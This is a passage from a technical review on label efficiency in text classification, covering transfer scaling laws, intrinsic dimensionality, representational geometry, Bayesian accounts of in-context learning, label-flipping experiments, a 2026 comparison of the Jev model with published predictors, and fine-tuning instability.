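In the formula, *L* is the loss after fine-tuning, *p* the amount of pretraining, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* the loss that no model can avoid. *G* is the "transfer gap", the part of the need for fine-tuning data that no amount of pretraining removes. If *G* is large, more pretraining on the same kind of text soon stops reducing the amount of fine-tuning data needed. The formula doesn't include model size, and according to the paper it is highly plausible that another formula would fit better.

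Both laws summarise measurements, whereas *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) derives learning curves mathematically for a simplified transformer layer that is pretrained and then fine-tuned with LoRA. The theory predicts the error after fine-tuning from the amount of data in each stage and the quality of the pretraining.

### How small a change to the weights is enough

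Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large adjusts 355 million weights, often with only a few thousand labels. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suggest that this works because the useful changes are very simple. They tested how simple by restricting training to a few random directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

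Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, and θ_d is a list of *d* numbers that all start at zero. The fixed random projection *P* turns these numbers into a change to every weight, so changing one number shifts all the weights in fixed random proportions. Training can adjust only these *d* numbers.

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained each model at 100 values of *d* between 10 and 10,000, with both the plain projection above and a version that uses a few of the *d* numbers to set how much each layer changes. Both tasks in the table involve classifying whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs and QQP about 363,000.

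| Model | MRPC, layers scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, layers scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

With scaled layers, RoBERTa-large needs 207 dimensions on MRPC and RoBERTa-base needs 896. To connect this with labels, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a classifier trained in this way:

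$$\text{error on new texts} \;\le\; \text{error on the training texts} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

*n* is the total number of labels, and *O* hides a constant factor. The formula doesn't include the total number of weights, so a model's size alone doesn't weaken the guarantee. The last term stays the same if *n* changes in proportion to *d*. On MRPC, *d* is 4.3 times smaller for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base, so a guarantee that needs 1,000 labels with the base model (500 per class) needs about 230 with the large one (115 per class). On QQP, *d* only falls from 896 to 774, so the large model would still need about 860 labels (430 per class).

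These figures compare guarantees, and the guarantees are very weak. If the hidden constant is 1, then with all 3,700 MRPC labels the last term is 0.49 for RoBERTa-base and 0.24 for RoBERTa-large. The bound therefore allows the base model's error rate to be 49 percentage points higher on new pairs than on the training pairs, which is about as bad as guessing on a two-class task. With 100 labels, the term for RoBERTa-large is 1.44, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

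An upper bound also can't show which of two models has the smaller gap between training and test error. The gap could be 5 points for the base model and 8 for the large one, and both bounds would still hold. The bound covers only models trained with the sliders, and Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few dimensions. They also measured *d* with the full training set, so it isn't clear what *d* would be with 50 labels.

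The measurements are more persuasive than the bound. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks after every 10,000 training steps. The dimension fell throughout pretraining. Checkpoints with a lower dimension also scored higher after fine-tuning and had a smaller gap between training and test scores. Pretraining therefore makes tasks simpler for a model even when its size doesn't change.

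The evidence about size is weaker. On MRPC, the intrinsic dimension tended to fall with size across a range of published models, including BART, T5 and XLNet, but these models also differ in pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues would have preferred to pretrain one kind of model at many sizes, but didn't have the resources. Which model has the lower dimension can also depend on how it is measured. With the plain projection, BERT-large needs more dimensions than BERT-base on MRPC.

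*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) extended the pattern to LLMs trained on mathematical reasoning. The study used a smaller version of LoRA that can train any number of parameters, down to one. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their best score. Qwen2.5-7B went from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems with 13 trained parameters.

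However, Morris and colleagues did not use fewer examples when they trained fewer parameters. Even when they adjusted only 13, they trained on the full set of about 7,500 problems for three passes. The 91% result also came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from whether the answers are correct. When the model learned from given solutions, as a classifier learns from given labels, it reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from written solutions also has to absorb irrelevant details of the wording. A class label contains hardly any such detail, so this may be less of a problem for classification.

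Measuring intrinsic dimension is also harder in LLMs. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) avoids random projections because they can work poorly in larger models, and counts LoRA parameters instead. That count is 2 × the number of adapted matrices × the width of the model × the LoRA rank. For a model of width 4,096, the smallest possible count is 8,192, with one adapted matrix and a rank of 1, so the method can't detect a dimension as low as 207. The minimum also rises with the width of the model, which would tend to hide any decrease in intrinsic dimension with size.

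### How far apart the classes lie

Another explanation concerns the vectors that a model computes before it sees any labels. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) analyses one of the simplest possible classifiers, which leaves the model's weights frozen. For the library, this classifier would average the vectors of the labelled physics abstracts to get a physics prototype, do the same for chemistry, and assign each new abstract to the nearer prototype.

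All possible physics abstracts form a cloud of points. The theory predicts the error from a few properties of two such clouds, *a* and *b*. With *m* labels per class, the share of texts from class *a* that the classifier gets wrong is approximately *H*(SNR), where *H*(*x*) is the area under a standard bell curve beyond *x*, and

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD} + \dfrac{V_b}{m} + V_a}}$$

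*R* is the radius of a cloud, the typical distance of a text from the centre of its class. *S* is the signal, the squared distance between the two centres divided by the squared radius of cloud *a*. The second term in the numerator is a bias that arises when one cloud is wider than the other, and it disappears as labels are added. *D* is the dimension of cloud *a*, roughly the number of directions in which its texts vary. *V*ₐ and *V*_b measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

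A high dimension helps here, whereas a low intrinsic dimension helped above, because the two dimensions measure different things. Intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which training must change the weights, while *D* counts the directions in which texts of the same class differ from each other. A prototype averaged from four abstracts differs from the true centre by a random error. If abstracts vary in many directions, a new abstract's deviation from the centre rarely lines up with that error, so the error does less harm.

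Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, derives a simpler formula for two clouds of the same shape that vary little along the line between their centres:

$$\text{error} \approx H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,S\sqrt{mD}\right)$$

Suppose physics and chemistry have *S* = 0.2 and *D* = 25. With 4 labels per class (8 in total), the formula gives an error of *H*(1), or about 16%. With 16 per class (32 in total), the error is *H*(2), or 2.3%. A model with *S* = 0.4 would reach 2.3% with 4 labels per class. Doubling the signal therefore cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters, and it takes only a 41% increase in the distance between the centres or a 29% decrease in both radii. Doubling the dimension cuts the number of labels needed by half.

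A model with better-placed clouds needs fewer labels, but the theory doesn't predict that a larger model has them. Measurements have to show that, and most of them are on images. Sorscher and colleagues took ResNet50, a vision network trained on 1,000 categories, and tested it on 1,000 others. Classification by prototypes was 98.6% accurate at telling two new categories apart with five labelled images per category (10 in total), and 92.0% accurate with one per category. An untrained copy of the network did little better than chance. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, both for this network and for recordings from macaque visual cortex.

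Vision networks that did better on the categories they were trained on also did better on new ones. Training on more categories helped too, but neither result isolates the effect of network size.

Sorscher and colleagues also built prototypes for the new categories without any labelled images of them. They converted word vectors for the category names into image vectors, using a single mapping fitted on the 1,000 old categories. These prototypes gave the correct category 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than prototypes made from one image, so a name was about as useful as one labelled example per class. Prototypes made from two or more images per class did better.

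Researchers have since applied the theory to other networks. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, attributed differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex mainly to the distance between centres, and differences across most layers of artificial vision networks mainly to the dimension. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses the theory to compare networks that learn visual rules, and *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) studies prototype classifiers with any number of classes.

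*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory mainly to one language model, Llama-3-8B, and compares its layers. Comparing smaller and larger models from one family would give more direct evidence about the effect of size.

The theory also leaves out fine-tuning, which moves the clouds of embeddings. It applies much better to logistic regression on frozen embeddings. In that setting, Buckmann and Hill found that Llama 2 did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. If the geometric account is right, the two models' clouds should be about equally easy to separate on those tasks.

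The formula gives one reason a lead might narrow. As labels are added, all the terms containing *m* shrink towards zero, but *V*ₐ does not change. Two models with different *D* but the same *S* and *V*ₐ therefore end up with the same error. A trained output layer can reach a lower error than prototypes because it can learn to ignore directions in which a class varies a lot.

### Recognising a task the model already knows

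Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the examples in a prompt only show a model which of many known tasks to perform. For instance, if a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Two examples can't teach a model the nationalities of famous people, but biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so the model already learned this pattern in pretraining.

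In their theory, every pretraining document follows a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and the model has learned how common each concept is and what text it produces. Given a prompt, the model averages its predictions over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is in light of the examples. Let θ* be the right concept, θ a wrong one and *S* the *n* examples, each a text *O* with its label. Ignoring some small corrections, Bayes' rule gives

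$$\frac{p(\theta^* \mid S)}{p(\theta \mid S)} \approx \frac{p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(O_i \mid \theta^*)}{p(O_i \mid \theta)}$$

The first fraction on the right is how common the right concept was in pretraining compared with the wrong one. Each example then multiplies the odds by how much better the right concept accounts for it. If this factor is *g* on average, the odds grow like *g*ⁿ. For the right concept to reach a probability of 95%, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes

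$$n \approx \frac{\log 19 + \log\left(p(\theta)/p(\theta^*)\right)}{\log g}$$

The table gives the number of examples for two invented values of each quantity.

| The wrong task was more common by a factor of | Each example favours the right task by a factor of 4 | By a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 examples | 56 examples |
| 1,000,000 | 13 examples | 176 examples |

These are total labels, not labels per class, so four examples can't cover the library's seven fields. On this account, the model can still use the fields without an example once it has identified the task as "name the field of this abstract".

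Rarity alone has little effect on the number of examples needed, since making the task 100,000 times rarer adds only 9 in the first column. A few examples are not enough when the right task is rare and also resembles a common one. For instance, an annotator's private rule for "urgent" might agree with the ordinary meaning of the word on most e-mails, so most labelled e-mails would give little evidence for one over the other. If pretraining never included the task, its prior probability is zero, and no number of examples can raise it.

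Xie and colleagues prove that the model identifies the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives enough evidence to outweigh an error caused by the format. The error arises because a list of unrelated examples looks unlike any pretraining document. Longer examples give more evidence, so both the texts and the labels help the model identify the task.

The test used artificial documents generated from five concepts, with up to 64 examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed five concepts absent from pretraining, and also when the model was pretrained on a single concept.

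The theory assumes a model that has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, so size plays no part in it, but larger transformers did better in the experiments. With 64 examples and the smallest vocabulary, accuracy was 60% for a transformer with 29 million parameters, 81% with 85 million and 85% with 115 million. The theory doesn't explain the gap between the two larger models, which predicted the pretraining text equally well, although their margins of error overlap. With the largest vocabulary, these two models scored 98.4% and 98.1% respectively.

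The best model in every setting was an LSTM, one of the smallest models tested. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. With 28 million parameters, it scored 96%, while the transformer with 115 million scored 85%. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM resembles the process that generated the documents. At least in this artificial setting, a suitable design mattered more than size.

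A larger model might need fewer examples if it has learned more tasks, including rare ones, but it then has more tasks to choose between. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound on the error that is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tasks the model knows, divided by the length of the prompt. A model that knows a million tasks would therefore need a prompt twice as long as one that knows a thousand to get the same guarantee. Knowing more tasks helps only when the larger model knows the right task and the smaller one doesn't.

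Real LLMs may not use Bayesian inference to learn from a prompt. A Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing each possible next example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year that found that LLMs violate this requirement and concluded that their in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The derivation by Xie and colleagues also covers only examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on a few labels might select a known task in a similar way, but they don't show that it does.

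### Observations that would separate the explanations

Model size alone can't explain how many labels are needed, because the number varies enormously between tasks even for a single model. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, mostly multiclass classification and question answering, with 50 to 5,000 labels in total. Some tasks needed a few dozen labels to reach human level and others needed thousands, and zero-shot accuracy didn't reliably predict which. This casts some doubt on the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects a task the model already knows, since a model that already does a task fairly well would then seem to need few labels.

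Je and Raffel found a better predictor, the similarity between the directions in which labelled examples push the model's weights. They measured it on 32 examples from the tenth of the texts on which the model was least confident. The more similar the directions were, the fewer labels the task tended to need (a rank correlation of 0.675). This fits the intrinsic-dimension account quite well, because a simple change to the weights should suffice when most examples push them the same way. Je and Raffel found that the measure also worked for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but they had to refit the formula that turned similarity into a prediction for each model.

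The four explanations can all be partly true. For instance, pretraining might push the classes apart, leaving fine-tuning only a small change to make. To tell how much each explanation contributes, researchers would need a family of models that differ only in size. The Ettin models come close, although the largest has only 1 billion parameters.

To test whether the transfer law carries over to labels, one could fine-tune models of every size with a new head and record how many labels per class each needs to reach the same score. If it does, each tenfold increase in size should divide that number by about the same factor, at least while labels are scarce, and the gain shouldn't stop at any particular size. Mosbach and colleagues found hardly any gain beyond 6.7 billion parameters, which is evidence against the law, but they tested only simple two-class tasks.

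If intrinsic dimension explains why larger models need fewer labels, two models with the same intrinsic dimension on a task should need about the same number of labels, whatever their sizes. For example, a small model late in pretraining and a larger one early in pretraining might both need 500 dimensions for a task. If the larger one still needed far fewer labels, intrinsic dimension would not explain the difference.

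Measuring how well the frozen vectors separate the classes before fine-tuning would show whether a larger model starts with better separation or only adapts better. Results from Buckmann and Hill and from Mosbach and colleagues hint that it only adapts better.

Unlike the other accounts, task recognition predicts that the names of the labels matter. If it is the main reason why larger models need fewer labels, swapping the names "physics" and "economics" in the library's labels should remove most of their lead. A model that learns from examples in a prompt would have to label physics texts as economics and economics texts as physics, a task that almost no document contains, instead of the very common task of labelling them correctly. The swap makes no difference to a model with a new head, so any advantage that comes from geometry or intrinsic dimension would remain.

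## Tests of label names, annotation rules and large sets of classes

If a large model needs few labels mainly because it recognises the task, wrong labels in its prompt should reduce accuracy only a little, while misleading class names should reduce it a lot. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 largely confirm this for smaller LLMs. The largest models of that time could also learn new meanings for the labels from examples. But on published tasks, a model with no training on the task rarely matched a method trained on its labels, often because the annotators had followed rules that the class names don't state.

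### Wrong labels in the prompt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and then replaced their labels with random ones from the same set of classes. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, 16 of them for classification. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification.

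Other changes did more harm. When the example texts were unrelated sentences from another source, most models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like and which answers were possible.

Random labels are a mild test, though, because half of them are correct by chance in a task with two classes. With only wrong labels, the classification performance of one 6-billion-parameter model fell by nearly 10%. Some models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. Min and colleagues ran GPT-3, the largest model, on only three of the classification datasets.

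*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels lowered performance significantly on almost all datasets when the examples resembled the text to be classified. Loukas and colleagues also chose similar examples for their 77 kinds of bank question, so correct labels probably make a bigger difference in such prompts than the average of 2.6 points.

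### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled negative, for example. They scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. With 16 examples per class on six binary tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with the 9.7% it would have scored if it had reversed all its answers. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

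Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models are better able to override the usual meaning of a label. The OpenAI models are weak evidence for this, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether text-davinci-002 is larger than the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, because they were trained on the same data and differ only in size. Wei and colleagues replaced the label names with "foo" and "bar" and gave 8 examples per class. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better. On easier tasks, such as sorting questions by type, even small models beat chance.

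Training on instructions made the models better at learning meaningless labels but worse at accepting new meanings for familiar ones. It raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. When the labels were reversed, the instruction-trained models never scored below chance, as they would have if they had followed the reversed labels.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. To measure recognition, they kept the class names and gave the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the class names with numbers that they reassigned for every prompt, so a model could get the answer only from the pairs of texts and numbers.

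Recognition hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. With 8 examples, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) was about 10 points above chance. Learning improved with larger models and more examples, though less on inference tasks than on sentiment. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when numbers replaced the label names as they did with the real names and correct labels.

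The Bayesian account, in which examples only help a model find a task it already knows, would explain why even a small LLM does fairly well with a few examples, but not why larger models benefit more from additional ones. Pan and colleagues caution that a large model might still be matching examples labelled with numbers to concepts from pretraining, which would be a more elaborate way of recognising a known task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognise a known task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition do worse at in-context learning.

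### Newer models

Later tests of reversed labels disagree. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open LLMs with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none of the models ever applied the reversed meanings correctly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned reversed labels from examples. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a new task.

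In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), fine-tuned models handled reversed labels much better than models that only saw examples in the prompt, which did badly. The task was to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. This is a single yes-or-no task, but it suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model a new meaning for a label when examples in a prompt fail to.

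Tests on models from 2026 have mostly used written definitions instead of examples. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, studied Jev and two open models with the same interface, Laya and Open-Jev. Each option had a name and a definition, such as "yes" and "A human should inspect this run." Sun and colleagues swapped the definitions between the two names. A model that follows the definitions would choose the same definition as before, under the other name. The table shows how often the models switched to a different definition.

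| Names of the two options | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| true / false | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| positive / negative | 4.2% | 48.3% | 23.4% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| random strings | 2.0% | 6.9% | 11.7% |

Jev changes up to 1.3% of its answers when it gets the same request twice, so its figures for 0/1 and random strings are close to noise. Open-Jev's figures are harder to interpret because it was only about 60% accurate before the swap.

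With two options, Laya did nearly as well with neutral names as with "yes" and "no". With 3 to 16 options, its accuracy fell from 56.4% with the original names to 27.8% with letters, and to 15.5% when Sun and colleagues moved each name to the next definition. Laya therefore depended on meaningful names to tell several options apart, even when it had all the definitions.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, traced the problem to how the software writes options into the model's input. Laya's input contains each option's name and definition, while VON, another open model, gets only the definition and is unaffected by names. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, the effect disappeared. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.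 They did not test Jev, whose code is closed.

They also deleted all the definitions, which changed Laya's accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than a point. In a synthetic test where only the definitions stated the rule, such as when to escalate a support ticket, renaming the options to "A" and "B" raised accuracy by 15 points. The model therefore may not apply an unusual rule written into a definition.

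### Jev in place of 24 published predictors

The altered labels above are artificial, but Šuppa and Kopčan tested how well label names and definitions work on real tasks. They chose 24 of 18,201 conference papers published between 2024 and 2026 and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, which got no labelled examples. They kept each paper's test data and metric, and took their questions from its prompts, guidelines and label definitions. One paper had no comparable test set, which left 46 test sets from 23 papers.

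Jev beat the published method, or came within half a point of it, on 12 of the 46 test sets. On eight of these, the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels either. It had been trained on them in 38 test sets, and Jev did as well on only four of those. Two of the four methods had used a few labelled examples, and two had used the full training data. In the two tests with full training data, Jev scored 91.3 and the trained method 90.7 on sorting scientific abstracts into 7 topics, and both scored 90.8 on assigning sentences in biomedical abstracts to 6 categories.

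These proportions don't describe text classification in general, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly did well and badly on the same test sets as Jev, so the failures are not unique to Jev.

For each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause:

| Main cause | Test sets |
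|---|---|
| An annotation convention that the class name doesn't state | 18 |
| A very large set of classes, or names that don't explain themselves | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

For example, in a dataset that sorts hateful posts into six kinds, the annotators by convention also used the class "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name literally and put 85 of the 900 test posts in this class, while the annotators had put 150 there. Even if all 85 were right, Jev would have found only 57% of the class. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels can learn that praise for a hate group belongs in this class, although the name doesn't suggest it.

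The count of 18 is approximate because the causes are judgements. An LLM proposed the 34 causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7. Only 5 of the 18 attributions to conventions were rated high confidence. One reason for choosing this cause was that a prompt improved with labelled data stated a convention and scored better, but that doesn't prove the convention caused the improvement.

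### Writing the conventions down

If missing conventions cause the errors, adding them to the prompt should help. Šuppa and Kopčan had used labelled data to improve their prompts. They then added 65 sentences from the improved prompts, each stating a convention, to the original questions. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.4. The complete improved prompts, combined with a small classifier fitted to Jev's answers, had raised scores by 14.4 points.

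The effect varied between tasks. In classifying the stance of tweets, two of the three sets of sentences raised the score by more than 9 points. On the hate dataset with "Incitement to Violence", one set lowered the score by 0.8 points and another raised it by 2.5. Removing the convention sentences from the improved prompts lowered the score by 1.3 points on average, which could be due to chance.

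The gain may have been small for several reasons, which Šuppa and Kopčan's experiment can't separate. The sentences may have captured only part of each convention, since the LLM that wrote them had to infer the rules from labelled examples. Jev may have followed the class names despite the added text, as it often did in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Some conventions may be easier to show than to describe, such as how hostile a post has to be before it counts as hate speech. Or conventions may explain less of the shortfall than Šuppa and Kopčan thought.

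A model also can't learn from label names how common each class is. Iqbal and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Jev and two open decision models gave to the classes of HateXplain. The averages for hate speech were 44 to 58%, while the annotators had given that label to 31% of the posts. On financial news, Jev's average for neutral was 41%, while the true share was 60%. The annotators of the financial news had judged it from an investor's point of view, which may have led them to label more of it neutral.

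A model can learn such class frequencies from few labels. Šuppa and Kopčan used labelled examples to adjust Jev's probabilities for each class, without changing the question. On 13 tasks, this closed a median of 9% of the gap to the published method with 50 labels and 22% with 100, while 400 labels added hardly anything more. Most of the gap therefore came from something other than class frequencies.

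### When there are many classes

Jev's median share of the published score was 0.87 on test sets with at most ten possible answers and 0.61 on those with a hundred or more. The next table shows a few of these tasks, each scored with its paper's own metric.

| Task | Possible answers | Jev | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a scientific abstract (SDPRA) | 7 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| Topic of a scientific abstract (arXiv) | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
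| Relation between two names in the news (NYT-FB) | 56 | 19.6 | 94.9 |
| Relation between two names (Wiki-WD) | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| Cyberattack technique (TRAM) | 737 | 44.0 | 77.0 |
| Codes for problems with medical devices (MADE) | 1,154 | 32.9 | 54.0 |

The number of classes explains only part of the decline. Jev did well with 53 scientific topics and very badly with 56 relations. The scientific topics have familiar names, and the published method for arXiv had also trained on only a few examples. Some very low scores come from the metric. One paper tested whether a model could narrow each CLINC150 request down to a single intent with a guaranteed error rate. Jev scored 0 because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals, although its first choice was correct for 92.6% of the requests.

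Every method still has difficulty when there are many classes. A set of 500 labelled texts would leave at least 237 of the 737 attack techniques without an example, a problem that also occurs on CLINC150. An LLM can still use the names of the missing classes, but those names may be too similar to tell the classes apart, as with failed and reversed top-ups in Banking77.

In-context learning also needs longer prompts. If a typical example takes 30 tokens, one example for each of the 737 techniques would add about 22,000 tokens to every request, and ten for each would add 221,000. A small model may fail with much shorter prompts. When Pecher and colleagues put examples in the prompt of Flan-T5-base, it assigned every text in the 14-class DBPedia dataset to the same class. It worked again when they used fewer classes or left out the examples. They suspect that the prompts had become too long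 for the model. Larger models often scored best well before their prompts were full, so having room for more examples doesn't guarantee that adding them will help.

Retrieving only the labelled examples most similar to each new text, as Loukas and colleagues did for Banking77, keeps the prompt short. It doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, because the system still needs the full labelled set to search. It can also leave out the right class if none of that class's examples resembles the new text.

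Another option is to divide the decision into steps. Jev accepts at most 255 options, so Šuppa and Kopčan split the 352 relations into two halves and then asked a final question. For the medical codes, they worked down the existing hierarchy. A mistake at an early step is hard to notice later. In the experiment by Iqbal and colleagues, a first classifier chose a group of intents. When that group didn't contain the right intent, the LLMs were still 70 to 84% confident in their answers, while DeBERTa's confidence fell to between 42 and 51%.

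Training on labels might solve some of these problems, but neither of the large 2026 comparisons fully tested this. Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned models only on tasks with at most 40 classes, and Iqbal and colleagues offered their models at most 22 options at a time.

### Do more classes raise or lower the crossover?

Two of the main results on the number of classes seem to conflict. Pecher and colleagues found that encoders needed far fewer labelled examples to outperform zero-shot prompting on multiclass tasks than on binary ones. Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa needed more labelled examples to outperform Jev as the number of classes rose.

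The two results conflict less when both are expressed in labels per class. The rise that Iqbal and colleagues describe is mostly in the total number of labels, since DeBERTa needed about as many labels per class on HWU64, which has 64 classes, as on HateXplain, which has 3. CLINC150 is an exception, since even about 100 labels per class were not clearly enough.

Counting examples per class makes the contrast between binary and multiclass tasks in Pecher and colleagues even larger. The kind of task probably matters more here than the number of classes, since their binary tasks require harder judgements than their multiclass tasks, which involve sorting texts by topic or request.

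The tasks in Iqbal and colleagues follow the same pattern, with judgements in the two three-class datasets and requests in the two largest. The three-class tasks had the earliest crossovers, though they should have had the latest if only difficulty for the encoder mattered. The strength of the untrained model probably explains this. Jev does poorly on hate speech and extremely well on requests, so the encoder has much less room to overtake it on requests.

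When trained on all the labels, DeBERTa scored 18.9 points above Jev on HateXplain, 11.8 on financial sentiment, 4.9 on TREC-6, 3.1 on HWU64 and 0.3 on CLINC150. The smaller the gap, the more labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev. Ranking the datasets by number of classes gives almost the same order, but doesn't explain why financial sentiment needed more labels than HateXplain, since both have three classes.

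The untrained models in the earlier comparison had different strengths. For film reviews, Pecher and colleagues gave the LLMs the class names "Negative" and "Positive", which provide nearly all the information a model needs. The names for the multiclass tasks were less helpful. One option for voice requests was "Musing", apparently meaning music. Jev had a description of every class, so it did not have this problem. The LLMs were therefore probably at a disadvantage on the multiclass tasks, which would have lowered the crossovers there.

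To isolate the effect of the number of classes, researchers would have to divide the same texts into few classes and then into many. Vajjala and Shimangaud came close to this with their voice commands. When they used 60 intents instead of 18 domains, the crossover rose from below 180 labels in total to about 600. Most of that increase comes from having more classes, but the number of labels needed per class also seems to have risen.

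## Checks on how reliable the label counts are

A reported crossover can move by hundreds of labels without any change in the models. It is too high if the researchers trained the encoder badly, or if the LLM's pretraining data included the benchmark. It is too low if they left validation labels out of the count or gave the LLM a poor prompt. A small test set can cause an error in either direction.

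### Encoder runs that fail

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large on four binary tasks. The runs on each task differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. On the three smaller tasks, with 2,500 to 8,600 training labels, scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points. On the fourth, film reviews with 67,000 labels, it was 0.3 points. The starting weights and the order affected scores about equally.

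Reporting only the best run raises a score considerably. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, the best of 625 runs reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. Part of that gain is luck, because Dodge and colleagues chose the best run using the same 277 texts on which they reported its score.

Some runs on the smaller tasks did no better than always choosing the more common class. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that such runs had not even learned their training examples. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving each of two classes a probability of 50%. The runs failed because the lower layers were getting almost no signal about how to change, not because the model had memorised a small training set.

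Part of the cause is a missing line in the training software. Adam, the usual method for updating weights, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both start at zero, so they are too low at first. The original version of Adam makes up for this by multiplying the step size by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

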